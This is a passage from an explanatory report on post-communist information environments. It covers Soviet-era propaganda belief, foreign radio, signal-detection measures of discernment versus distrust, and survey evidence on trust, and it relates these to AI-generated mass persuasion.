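# What post-communist information environments reveal about public resilience to AI-scale manipulation

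## What counts as resilience to manipulation, and how does it differ from distrust?

Post-communist countries are the former Soviet states and the formerly communist states of Central and Eastern Europe. Until 1989–91, their ruling parties controlled newspapers and broadcasting and used them for propaganda (systematic communication by a state or political force to shape opinion, whether true or false). Many people in the region have since faced partisan state media and Russian disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive). Political scientists and psychologists have spent decades studying how people with this history judge the news. Their findings are now relevant beyond the region because artificial intelligence (AI) can produce persuasive text, images, video and conversation far more cheaply than any propaganda ministry could.

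Observers disagree about whether post-communist publics resist propaganda. After a 2017 US Senate hearing on Google, Facebook and Twitter, Jecan (2017) reported Senator Angus King's suggestion that Eastern Europe had developed a natural barrier to propaganda and that Americans should learn from it. Jecan saw some merit in the idea because people in the former communist countries had found ways to read and write between the lines. The historian Cynthia Hooper (2022) similarly argued that Russians have no record of gullibility, but added that they may disbelieve official media and still let themselves be deceived. Others conclude from public support for Vladimir Putin that propaganda has brainwashed the country. Asked about this disagreement in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Anton Shirikov, a political scientist who studies Russian propaganda, answered "somewhere in the middle,"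 saying that Russians, like people everywhere else, are often susceptible to misinformation.

A gloomier view is also possible, that people who have heard too many lies end up believing nothing. A Russian columnist wrote in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that Western societies are becoming like the post-communist countries in this way. If that is right, the region's experience shows where Western societies are heading more than it offers them useful lessons.

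### Three rival hypotheses

The learned-skill hypothesis is that long exposure to propaganda trains people, through practice, to separate true claims from false ones. A reader who compares the newspaper's account of the harvest with what is in the shops gets feedback, and after some years may recognize the tricks on sight. This skill could be real but too narrow to help much with new material, since the stock phrases of a party newspaper are poor preparation for a forged video or a chatbot that tailors its argument to each user.

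The generalized-distrust hypothesis holds that propaganda left people with a habit of disbelief, which they now apply to reliable and unreliable sources alike. The political scientist Richard Rose called distrust "a pervasive legacy of Communist rule." The philosopher Hannah Arendt had made the general argument in a 1973 interview, saying that when everybody always lies, "nobody believes anything any longer." (Berkowitz (2024), in *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations*, gives the original remark; a polished version circulates on social media.) She reasoned that a lying government has to keep changing its lies, so its subjects never have one stable falsehood to believe. Early survey evidence fits this theoretical argument only loosely. Mishler and Rose (1997), in *Trust, distrust and skepticism*, examined trust in fifteen institutions across nine Central and Eastern European countries. They expected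 to find distrust, but found that a milder skepticism predominated.

The remaining possibility is that communist-era propaganda had little lasting effect, because present institutions and loyalties matter more. *What Are the Origins of Political Trust?* (Mishler and Rose, 2001) compared cultural explanations, which trace political trust to upbringing and long-standing habits of trusting other people, with institutional explanations, which trace it to how well the current government and economy perform. Institutional explanations did much better across the ten post-communist countries studied. This result concerns trust in institutions and may not extend to how people judge news, but *Filtering the News* (Shirikov, 2024) points the same way. It found that Russians told true headlines from false about as well as people elsewhere, while loyalty to Putin strongly affected which political stories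 they believed.

These hypotheses can be partly true together. Someone might have learned to see through one kind of official lie and also stopped trusting anyone. But the hypotheses lead to very different advice. If exposure builds skill, other societies could try to teach that skill without going through decades of lying. If exposure builds distrust, a flood of manipulation does harm even when nobody believes it. If the effect of past exposure has faded, having lived with propaganda protects nobody, and the things to look after are today's press and politics.

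### The environments under comparison

Before 1989–91 a single party decided what newspapers and broadcasters could report. Rival accounts reached people mainly through foreign radio, underground publications and talk, and how strictly the authorities policed these varied by country and decade. Private newspapers and commercial television followed, along with new ways of controlling them. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) describes several. In Czechia the Mafra media group gave favorable coverage to the party of its owner, the politician Andrej Babiš. In Poland the Law and Justice party, which governed until December 2023, took over the state broadcaster. In Hungary, after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, oligarchs close to the government bought outlets that foreign investors had abandoned, and the ruling party captured nearly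 all of the media. But neither the Polish nor the Hungarian government had a monopoly. About 60 percent of Hungarians still got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded channel that stressed its independence, and Poland's most-watched channel, TVN, was critical of the government.

Press freedom now varies enormously across post-communist countries. Estonia has one of the freest presses in the world, and The Conversationalist (2019) cited it in describing Eastern Europe as quick to recognize the threat of online propaganda. In Russia, Hooper recounts, within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the authorities had shut down independent outlets, blocked Facebook and Twitter, and made it a crime, with up to 15 years in jail, to pass on information that contradicted official sources. Researchers can use this contrast to test how much the past matters. Estonians and Russians share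 a Soviet past but now have very different media, so if the past governs how people judge news, the two publics should still resemble each other. The comparison is imperfect because Estonia came under Soviet rule only in 1940, more than two decades after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, and the two populations remember that rule quite differently.

### Resilience, distrust and cynicism

Resilience is the ability to reject false claims while still accepting true ones, and to keep acting on what one knows. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people in 19 countries judged statements about the war in Ukraine, argues that spotting falsehoods is only a limited form of resilience if a person also rejects true information. For example, someone might correctly dismiss a forged recording of a candidate, then wrongly dismiss a genuine flood warning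 on the same grounds.

Distrust can be compatible with resilience. Peißker and colleagues argue that citizens should be less trusting where politicians have captured the media, and that high trust in the media may be a sign of weakness there. Distrust becomes *generalized* when it no longer depends on the source's record. Norris makes a similar distinction in *In Praise of Skepticism*. For Norris, a skeptic predicts reasonably well how an institution will behave, based on its past performance and the safeguards against dishonesty, while a credulous person overestimates the institution and a cynical person underestimates it.

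In this report, cynicism means the belief that everyone in public life lies for gain, so finding out the truth is not worth the effort. Cynics may be quite good at recognizing lies but not act on what they recognize. In a passage from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that Berkowitz reproduces, Arendt described followers who, when shown proof that their leaders had lied, claimed to have known all along and admired the leaders' cleverness. The definition of resilience therefore includes acting on what one knows, because a public that recognizes lies but does nothing about them poses little danger to the liar.

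Distrusting a source does not always mean rejecting what it reports. In *Harnessing Distrust*, Alyukov (2023) ran focus groups in which Russian viewers watched state television reports about Ukraine. Their general suspicion of media and politics undermined state television's authority, but it could also make a story more believable when the story portrayed politicians as schemers. Surveys of trust in broadcasters are therefore a poor substitute for testing how people judge particular claims.

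AI-scale manipulation means attempts to sway opinion with AI-generated text, images, video or conversation, which is cheap enough to produce in very large amounts. Readers of a party newspaper knew who owned it and could discount its contents accordingly. AI-generated material can arrive under thousands of invented names, or in a private conversation that no journalist or neighbor sees, so the reader may not have even a source's reputation to judge it by. AI can also correct false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking with an AI system lowered belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. In this literature, misinformation means inaccurate information, whatever the intent of the person passing it on.

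### How to measure discernment separately from doubt

Suppose a survey shows people ten false headlines, and Bulgarians believe fewer of them than Belgians do. Bulgarians may be better at detecting falsehood, or they may believe fewer headlines of any kind. Researchers can't tell which from a survey that includes only false headlines, and many studies of misinformation have had this design.

Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish resilience from distrust. Psychologists first applied it to perception, in experiments where listeners reported whether a faint tone was present. Some listeners have sharper hearing, and some are quicker to answer yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard separating these two things as the theory's main contribution to psychology. With news, true claims replace the tone and false claims replace silence.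 The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that the same person calls true. These two rates fully describe the person's performance, because the share of true claims wrongly rejected is 1 − H and the share of false claims rightly rejected is 1 − F.

The theory assumes that every claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible, and that these impressions can be placed on a line. True claims feel more plausible than false ones on average, but plausibility varies within each group, so the two distributions overlap. The reader believes any claim that falls above a cutoff, called the criterion. Raising the cutoff makes the reader believe fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. A reader can believe more true claims and fewer false ones only if the two distributions overlap less.

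Discernment, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime," is the distance between the centers of the two humps. Signal detection theory calls it sensitivity. Response bias, c, is a person's tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, whatever their actual truth, and it corresponds to the position of the cutoff:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion to a position on a standard bell curve, which is centered at zero and measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. It gives the point that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the center, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the center, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

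H is the share of the true hump that lies above the cutoff, so z(H) is how far the center of that hump sits above the cutoff. Likewise, z(F) is how far the center of the false hump sits above the cutoff, and it is negative if the center is below. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the cutoff and leaves d′, the distance between the humps. Averaging the two gives how far the midpoint between the humps lies above the cutoff. The formula for c reverses the sign of that average, so a positive c means a strict cutoff and a negative c a lenient one. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the humps are centered at 0 and 2 and the cutoff is at 0.5, which gives a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5, which describes a good judge who is inclined to say yes.

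Two hypothetical people each judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Person A believes 70 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. Person B believes 45 of the true claims and 12 of the false ones.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed (H) | 70% | 45% |
| False claims believed (F) | 30% | 12% |
| z(H) | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| z(F) | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
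| Response bias (c) | 0 | 0.65 |
| Correct judgments out of 200 | 140 | 133 |

Person B is no better than Person A at telling true claims from false ones. B has a stricter cutoff for believing any claim, and so also rejects 55 of the 100 true ones. A test that counted only the false claims would make B look far more resilient than A. Evaluations of prebunking, the practice of warning people of a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it, can make the same mistake. A prebunking lesson that only made A as strict as B would look like a success on any test made up only of falsehoods.

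### When strictness pays, and what the numbers leave out

Whether B's strictness is a fault depends on how many of the claims B reads are true. When half are true, A makes more correct judgments, but when fewer than about 42 percent are true, B does. If only one claim in ten is true, B judges about 84 percent of all claims correctly, while A still judges 70 percent correctly. So a person could have acquired B's habits for good reason when the press mostly lied, then made more mistakes because of them once the press became mostly truthful. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, note that people read far more true news than false, so rejecting true news may distort their beliefs more than accepting false news does.

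AI-scale manipulation could shift that balance by adding false claims in bulk. A high score is a poor guide when most claims are false, even though the shift would seem to favor B. If nine claims in ten were false, a person who rejected every claim would be right 90 percent of the time and would have learned nothing. B would score 84 percent and still miss more than half of the few true claims. Strictness limits the damage from lies but does not help a person find out what is happening.

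Both d′ and c depend on the two humps being bell-shaped and equally wide, which researchers cannot check if people only answer "true" or "false." Many studies use a simpler score, the share of true claims believed minus the share of false claims believed. That score mixes discernment with bias, so A scores 40 points and B only 33, although their d′ is the same. Pfänder and Altay used this kind of score because they had only average ratings for most studies, and they confirmed that their main results held with d′ and c where they had the raw data.

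The choice of headlines also matters, probably more than the choice of formula. Almost all the studies that Pfänder and Altay combined took their false news from fact-checkers. In three American studies that collected fresh headlines automatically, people were worse at telling true news from false and leaned toward believing what they saw. This makes d′ scores from different countries hard to compare unless the headlines were about equally difficult.

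People who say they distrust institutions do not reliably have a high c. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, asked 634 people at Chilean universities to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. Those with more reflexive distrust of government and the official press believed more of the false headlines (a correlation of 0.28) and had lower discernment (−0.25). Their response bias hardly differed from other people's, and the slight difference was toward belief. The correlations are small, the participants were mostly students, and the headlines were easy for them, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results warn against treating low trust reported in a poll as evidence of a strict cutoff, let alone of skill.

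A person's cutoff also varies with the subject. Pfänder and Altay found that people were about equally good at telling true news from false whether or not it suited their politics, but were much more doubtful of news that didn't. A loyal government supporter can therefore doubt most of what its critics say while readily believing its allies, and an average over all headlines would hide this.

The three hypotheses predict different patterns in d′ and c. If exposure to communist propaganda left a skill, people with more exposure should have a higher d′ than otherwise similar people with less. If it left generalized distrust, they should have a higher c for both welcome and unwelcome claims, with little or no gain in d′. If it had little lasting effect, neither measure should depend on years lived under communism, and both should vary with people's current news sources and political side. Finding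 that people in the region can tell true from false, or that they doubt too much, would not distinguish between these hypotheses, because both results are typical elsewhere. Across 194,438 participants in 40 countries, Pfänder and Altay found good discernment on average and a slight excess of doubt. To detect cynicism, in the sense of knowing what is true but not bothering to act on it, researchers have to study what people do with what they know, because no headline test can measure that.

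## Did people believe official propaganda under communist rule?

The learned-skill and generalized-distrust hypotheses both assume that people under communist rule noticed the lying. If most of them believed what the newspapers told them, they got little practice at spotting falsehoods and had little reason to become distrustful. What they believed is hard to establish, because the Soviet authorities kept foreign pollsters out and published little of their own research. Western researchers instead questioned emigrants and Soviet tourists abroad. Their evidence suggests that people rejected some official claims and accepted many others, and that whether they believed a claim depended heavily on whether they had another way to find out.

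### What refugees and emigrants said

The first large study was the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System. A team under Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer questioned more than 3,000 Soviet refugees in Europe and the United States in 1950 and 1951, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 99* (2011). The US Air Force paid about $1 million for the work, according to Engerman's history of the project. Most of the refugees filled out questionnaires. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953) reports that more than 600 gave interviews, which Bauer said the team tried to limit to twelve hours each.

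Few of these people had set out to flee the Soviet Union. The Germans had taken most of them as prisoners of war or workers, The Harvard Crimson reported in 1956. But they had since chosen not to go home, and all of them hoped to stay in the West (Millar, *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, 1984). That gave them good reason to sound hostile to the Soviet system, so their praise for it is more informative than their criticism. In *The Soviet Citizen* (1959), Inkeles and Bauer described people who resented the secret police and the collective farms but approved of state medical care and free schooling.

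Millar directed a successor, the Soviet Interview Project, which questioned 2,793 people who had emigrated to the United States between 1979 and 1982, most of them Jewish. The response rate was 79 percent, which is high for people who often still had relatives in the Soviet Union. Interviewers asked about each person's last five years of ordinary life before planning to emigrate, so that the difficulty of leaving would not affect their answers. These emigrants were also selective about which parts of the Soviet system they rejected. They strongly favored private farming and just as strongly favored public medical care, and their answers hardly varied with how Jewish they considered themselves.

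Even people who left approved of public clinics, which shows that they had not simply believed the opposite of every official message. Their approval isn't evidence that propaganda worked, though, since they had used the clinics and could judge for themselves.

The Harvard interviewers found that the young and well educated were the most supportive of the system, but Millar's team found that they were the most alienated, even though they reported getting more than their share of its material benefits. A peasant's child who became an engineer in the 1930s and an engineer's child who graduated in 1975 heard many of the same slogans but compared them with very different lives. It is therefore risky to treat "exposure to communism" as the same experience for everyone.

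Millar also explains that a figure from a biased sample can serve as an upper or lower limit if researchers know which way the bias runs. Fewer than 30 percent of the emigrants had read samizdat, the illegal literature that people copied and passed around, and some had to ask what the word meant. The share in the Soviet population as a whole was almost certainly smaller.

### What travelers said about foreign radio

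Radio Liberty's sample leaned the other way, toward Communist Party members. The US government funded the station to broadcast to the Soviet Union in its own languages, and the station's managers wanted to know who was listening. *Under the Radar* (2022), Parta's memoir of running this research, describes how interviewers struck up conversations with Soviet tourists, sailors and business travelers in Western Europe, often in shops or at friendship societies, and steered them toward radio. Soviet officials screened people before letting them travel. A quarter of those interviewed belonged to the Party, compared with 9 percent of Soviet adults. If anything, such people would have understated how much they listened to foreign stations.

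*Discovering the Hidden Listener* (Parta 2007) used more than 50,000 of these interviews, conducted between 1972 and 1990, to estimate that Western radio reached about a quarter of Soviet adults each week from 1978 onward. A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adjusted for the travelers' age, sex and education, but Parta concedes that nothing could adjust for their loyalty. The estimate alone would deserve only modest confidence, but Soviet sociologists arrived at nearly the same number. Around 1980, the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute of Sociology surveyed 6,365 people in six cities, and 27 percent said they listened weekly. Parta takes this figure from a paper that Elena Bashkirova, a former researcher at the institute, presented in 2004.

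In the Soviet survey, 37 percent also said they trusted Western radio completely or partly, 32 percent said they did not, and 31 percent offered no opinion. Admitting such trust to a state researcher took some courage, so 37 percent is probably too low. Still, the answers suggest that the public had not entirely replaced Soviet media with Western media. The American researcher Maury Lisann, whom Parta quotes, estimated from Soviet publications in 1975 that 20 to 30 percent of the population, perhaps more, doubted all Soviet information sources, which would mean that most people still believed at least some of them.

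### How people checked the news, and what checking required

People who read between the lines treated a newspaper or broadcast as evidence of what its editors had been ordered to put out. On the evening of November 10, 1982, Soviet television replaced its scheduled entertainment with solemn music, and many viewers guessed that someone important had died. The next day they learned that it was Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. They could guess because one authority controlled everything on the air and rarely departed from routine. A viewer with fifty competing channels could not have inferred a death from a change of program on one of them.

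The method also required background knowledge. Readers who had held leading posts tended to skim an article for the critical or policy-relevant passages, while less educated readers read it word for word. Even a skilled reader could often tell only that something had happened, and had to look elsewhere to find out what.

People could check some official claims against their own experience. Soviet emigrants in the early 1980s complained so often about food that Parta's office began publishing reports on prices and shortages. They also brought with them a joke about something long and green that smelled of sausage. The answer was the train from Moscow, because people from small towns had to go to the big cities to buy food. Anyone who made that trip had reason to doubt a story about record harvests, but the trip gave them no way to check a report from Afghanistan.

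People turned to friends for news of events they could not see for themselves. Bauer and David Gleicher used the Harvard material to study word-of-mouth news and reported in 1953 that peasants relied on it instead of newspapers, while better-educated people used it to supplement and correct what they read. Word of mouth was still important a generation later. In 4,496 interviews with urban travelers from the late 1970s, Parta found that 49 percent got local news this way, the same share as from newspapers, compared with 38 percent from television.

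People talked this way only when they trusted the other person not to report it. Party members relied on word of mouth about half as much as non-members, presumably because they had more to lose, but they listened to Western radio just as often. Much of what friends passed on had come from foreign stations, so someone who heard a story on the BBC and then from a neighbor might think two sources had confirmed it when both reports came from the same broadcast.

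To hear foreign radio, people needed a shortwave set and a signal strong enough to get through jamming, the noise that Soviet transmitters broadcast on the same frequencies. After the authorities stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988, its weekly reach rose from between 5 and 10 percent of adults to 15 or 16 percent. Listeners also needed a reason to believe the station. Parta reports that 39 percent of listeners in 1985 tuned in partly to verify information they already had, though far more wanted the latest news or news they could not get from domestic media.

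Listeners found some foreign stations more believable than others. Parta scored credibility as the percentage of listeners who found a station credible minus the percentage who did not. In 1987 the BBC scored 56, Radio Liberty 38 and the Voice of America, the US government's official station, 33. Listeners complained more often that the two American stations were slanted than that the BBC was. This is some of the better evidence from the period for the learned-skill hypothesis, because these people graded sources instead of believing or dismissing them all. But they had chosen to listen, and may have been careful judges to begin with.

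Opportunities to check official claims varied widely by region. According to Parta's memoir, about half of Eastern European adults listened to Western radio after the 1950s, compared with a third of adults in Soviet cities. Poles also had a Catholic Church that the party did not control and, from the late 1970s, a large underground press. In Soviet Central Asia, few people listened to foreign stations. An elderly Pole may therefore have had much more practice at checking official claims than an elderly Uzbek who lived under communist rule for about as long.

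### Where official messages took hold

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet media took a week to admit it, then described the flight as a deliberate American provocation. Over the next two months, Parta's interviewers asked 274 Soviet travelers which account they believed. The Soviet version was accepted by 80 percent of those who did not listen to Western radio and 18 percent of those who did. Over half of the listeners believed the Western version, and 30 percent said they didn't know which to believe.

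That gap probably overstates the broadcasts' effect. In earlier interviews, Parta grouped urban travelers by their views on civil liberties, and almost 80 percent of the most liberal group listened to Western radio, a far higher share than in any other group. These listeners might have doubted the official story anyway, and Parta accepts that the broadcasts may have done little more than reinforce the views of people who were already critical.

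Rejecting the Soviet version also didn't quite show discernment, because the Western version included a doubtful claim too. President Reagan told Americans that the pilot could not have mistaken the plane for anything but a civilian airliner, but by Parta's own account, Soviet air defenses took it for a spy plane. A proper test of discernment would also have asked listeners whether they believed Reagan's claim.

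The 80 percent figure is harder to dismiss. Some of these travelers may have been cautious with a foreigner. But most had heard Soviet propaganda all their lives, and when they had no rival account, they said they believed it.

Access to a rival account did not always stop people from accepting the official one. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981 to crush Solidarity, the independent trade union, Parta's office reported that only 15 percent of Soviet travelers surveyed favored liberalization in Poland, while 71 percent opposed it. People who did not listen to Western radio opposed it almost unanimously, but the radio audience was so large that many listeners must have opposed it too. Parta attributes this to Soviet media playing on feelings people already had, including a dislike of strikes, fear for the security of the Soviet bloc and some prejudice against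 Poles. An unofficial poll inside the Soviet Union produced similar results, so the travelers' loyalty cannot fully explain the finding.

The official history of the Second World War was persuasive for a different reason: much of it was true. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people, and the story of sacrifice and victory matched what families had lived through. But it left out the secret agreement of 1939 in which Stalin and Hitler divided Eastern Europe, and it blamed the Germans for the murder of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, which the Soviet secret police had committed. Most Soviet citizens had no way to discover either fact. Many Polish families could work out the truth about Katyn because their relatives' letters had stopped in the spring of 1940, when the men were in Soviet hands and the Germans were more than a year from reaching Katyn.

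Personal knowledge of this kind also disappears with the people who have it. In Millar's survey, older emigrants called Stalin's rule the worst period of Soviet history, while younger ones chose Brezhnev's. Millar suggests that the young gave Stalinism less weight because they had not experienced it and had learned only a sanitized version. Although the young were more critical in most other respects, this omission of facts seems to have worked on them. They may also have resented Brezhnev more because they had lived under him.

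### West German television in East Germany

People who seek out foreign media may already differ from those who don't, so comparing listeners with non-listeners cannot isolate the effect of the media. Most East Germans could watch West German television at home, but the signal did not reach some areas, notably the one around Dresden, which lies in a valley far from the transmitters. Because people there had not chosen to go without it, Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, treated the difference in reception as a natural experiment, using surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret.

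Their method uses an "instrument," something that changes what people watch but has no other connection to their political views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of people watch West German television where there is a signal and 10 percent do where there isn't, and that support for the regime is 8 points higher where there is a signal. If reception affects support only through viewing, the additional 80 percent of people who watch must account for all 8 points. Dividing 8 by 0.8 gives an effect of 10 points on those who watch because they have a signal.

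Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television made East Germans more content with their lives and raised their support for the communist government. Researchers had generally expected foreign media to undermine authoritarian rule. Kern and Hainmueller's explanation, which Hainmueller repeats in the summary *Media Effects*, is that people watched primarily for entertainment. Western films and serials made life in East Germany easier to put up with.

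This result depends on Dresden being similar to the rest of the country apart from its television reception. If people there were unhappier for some other reason, the calculation would wrongly attribute the difference to television. Fear is a less serious objection. It may have led people everywhere to overstate their support, but it would produce this pattern only if people with good reception were more afraid than people without it.

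The finding complicates the idea that foreign broadcasts served as a check on propaganda, but doesn't contradict it. Viewers could use the broadcasts to check a news story, but most tuned in for something else. Soviet audiences may also have tuned in for entertainment more often than the traveler interviews suggest. About 69 percent of listeners in the Academy of Sciences survey gave music and entertainment as a reason for tuning in, compared with about 20 percent of Parta's travelers. Parta suspects that the travelers were unusually interested in politics and included too few young people. The size of a foreign station's audience is therefore a poor guide to how many people used it to check what their government told them.

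### Going along without believing

People who disbelieved the newspapers could still march, vote and applaud. In his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He has no strong views about uniting the workers, but headquarters sent him the sign, everyone displays one, and if he refused, he could lose his job or his children could lose their education. Everyone understands the sign as a promise to behave. He would be embarrassed to display a sign saying he was afraid, and the slogan lets him show obedience without admitting fear. In Havel's view, the system could function without his believing the slogan as long as he kept displaying it.

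The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting in public what one wants in private. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argued that East Europeans, by hiding their discontent, had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. This would explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised even their participants.

Suppose ten people work in an office, and all ten privately want the government gone. One will protest alone. Two others will join once they see two people protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, and so on up to nine. The first person goes out, nobody follows, and the government appears to have nine supporters out of ten. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and will join after seeing just one. That makes two protesters, which brings out the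 third person, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

This matters for judging resilience, because resilience includes acting on what one knows. The nine who stay indoors in the first version have not given up on the truth, and they would act if a few others went first. They look like cynics because they know what they think and do nothing about it. Observers cannot tell from silence alone whether people are cynical or waiting for others to act.

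Kuran assumes people had a private opinion to hide. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, doubted that they always did. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), he used interviews, letters and diaries to study the last generation to come of age before Gorbachev's reforms. By then, party language had hardened into formulas that officials copied from earlier speeches. At meetings of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, members raised their hands for resolutions they had barely listened to. Voting kept them in good standing and left them free to do things they cared about. Yurchak argued that they weren't lying, because they weren't really asserting anything, and that many of them sincerely believed in socialist ideals such as equality and education.

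If Yurchak is right, long exposure to propaganda may have given people much less practice in judging truth than the learned-skill hypothesis implies. In signal detection terms, someone who raises a hand without considering whether the resolution is true has scored neither a hit nor a false alarm, and has learned only when to raise a hand. But Yurchak's evidence comes largely from educated city people in the late Soviet period, so it would be a mistake to extend it to everyone. Treating official slogans as empty ritual was surely harder during Stalin's terror, or in Poland under martial law.

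Yurchak's interviews also took place after the Soviet system had started to collapse, which makes their reliance on memory a particular problem. Kuran (1989) observed that revolutions that surprise everyone seem unsurprising in hindsight. Once a regime has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to recall private doubts, whereas before they had good reason to hide any they had. Older Russians asked about the Korean airliner today might well answer differently from the travelers who were asked in the autumn of 1983.

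## Did communist rule cause the low trust measured since 1989?

Communist rule probably caused some of the low trust. East Germans who lived among more secret police informers, and people who now live near former Soviet labor camps, are somewhat less trusting than similar people elsewhere. But the effects are small, trust kept falling after communism ended, and some countries that were never communist score just as low. The best evidence also concerns police repression, whereas the generalized-distrust hypothesis is that propaganda caused the distrust.

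### How low trust is

The World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since the 1980s, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026*, a ranking of European countries by their likely resistance to disinformation, lists the percentage who say that most people can be trusted:

| Post-communist | % | Never communist | % |
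|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 33.9 | Denmark | 73.9 |
| Ukraine | 28.4 | United Kingdom | 40.2 |
| Poland | 24.1 | France | 26.3 |
| Bulgaria | 17.1 | Portugal | 16.9 |
| Romania | 12.1 | Greece | 8.4 |
| Albania | 2.8 | Cyprus | 6.6 |

If every country counts equally, the average is about 19 percent for the 20 post-communist countries in the index and 42 percent for the other 20, excluding Germany, half of which was communist. But Greece, Cyprus, Portugal and Turkey all fall below the post-communist average. A history of dictatorship in general doesn't explain the pattern well either. Spain and Portugal both emerged from right-wing dictatorships in the 1970s, yet Spain's figure, 41 percent, is more than twice Portugal's.

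The gap is narrower for trust in institutions. *Communist Legacies and Political Values and Behavior* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2011) analyzed surveys from 1989 to 2004 in which people rated their confidence in political parties from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). People nearly everywhere had little confidence in parties, and the average was slightly lower in post-communist countries (0.96) than elsewhere (1.1).

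Polling by the Reuters Institute, which Open Society Institute – Sofia compares with its own scores, found that 63 percent of Bulgarians sometimes or often avoid the news, more than in any other country polled. In the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, the figure is around 30 percent or lower. Turks and Greeks avoid the news almost as much as Bulgarians do, so this looks more like a habit of southeastern Europe than a legacy of communism. Avoiding the news is also only indirect evidence of distrust, since people may do it because the news depresses them.

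### Three explanations that overlap

One explanation is that life under communism taught people to be distrustful. If so, people who lived under it longer, or under a harsher version, should trust less. Another is that people trusted each other well enough until 1989, and the economic collapse that followed ruined that trust. If so, trust should have fallen during the 1990s, and fallen most where the recession was deepest. A third is that people distrust their institutions because those institutions work badly now, in which case trust should rise and fall with the economy and the quality of government.

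Writers on the region often assume that communist rule caused its low trust. In *Conspiracy Beliefs in Post-Communist Europe*, Bałandynowicz-Panfil, Łosiewicz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,641 unvaccinated people in Poland, Romania and Slovenia and traced the region's distrust of institutions to communist-era censorship. But everyone they analyzed lived in a post-communist country, so the survey can't show whether communist rule made any difference. Testing that would require comparing them with people who had less exposure to communist rule, or none.

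Even with a good comparison, the explanations are hard to separate. Pop-Eleches and Tucker point out that the recessions of the 1990s resulted partly from the distorted economies communism left behind. If a Bulgarian lost her job when her obsolete factory closed in 1996 and has trusted nobody since, her distrust could be evidence for any of the three explanations. Researchers usually adjust for the state of the economy, but doing so may remove part of communism's effect on trust from their estimates.

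### Years lived under communism

Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that people in post-communist countries had slightly more confidence in parties the longer they had lived under communism, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure bred distrust. Each additional year went with about 0.004 points more confidence on the four-point scale, so someone with 40 years of communism scored roughly 0.16 points higher than someone with none. Countries that had been Soviet since before the Second World War also had a smaller shortfall than the rest of Eastern Europe, although that difference could have been chance.

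Age explains some of this. A Pole who had lived under communism for 40 years was at least 50 in a 1999 survey, and older people in countries that were never communist also had more confidence in parties, though the increase per year was about half as large. But age could make a strong negative effect look positive only if it mattered far more in the East.

To find out who these trusting older people were, Pop-Eleches and Tucker used seven questions about democracy to separate people who trusted parties and supported democracy from those who trusted parties but didn't much support it. Longer exposure made people more likely to be in the undemocratic group and had no clear effect on whether they were in the democratic one. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suspected that this undemocratic trust was left over from blind trust in the Communist Party. If they were right, decades of one-party rule left some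 people too trusting, which the generalized-distrust hypothesis doesn't predict.

Comparing East and West Germans is cleaner, because by 1997 they lived under nearly the same political institutions. East Germans scored about 0.08 points lower on confidence in political parties, which was about half the gap between post-communist and other countries in the same period, after adjustments for those countries' economies and political systems. But East Germans had also lived through the collapse of their economy, and many had lost their jobs, so the comparison can't show whether the dictatorship or its end made them less trusting.

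### Informers in East Germany

A better test compares East Germans with each other. In the 1980s the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbors. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether people who had lived among more informers were less trusting after reunification.

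The study compared neighboring counties on either side of a district border, which could be very similar and still have quite different numbers of informers. East Germany's districts had no power to make laws and carried out orders from Berlin, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. Simply comparing counties that had many informers with counties that had few could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already uncooperative.

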